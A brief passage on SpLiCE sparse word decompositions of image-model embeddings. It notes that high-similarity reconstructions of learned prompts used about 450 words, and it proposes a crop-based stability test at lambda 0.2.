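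The decompositions of the learned prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, so a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee sensible words at the top of the list. They also used about 450 words per prompt, far more than a readable description of an image. A shorter list has fewer small weights that can shift, but replacing one word changes more of the description. Decomposing several crops of the same photograph at λ = 0.2 and counting the words they share would show how stable SpLiCE's image descriptions are.
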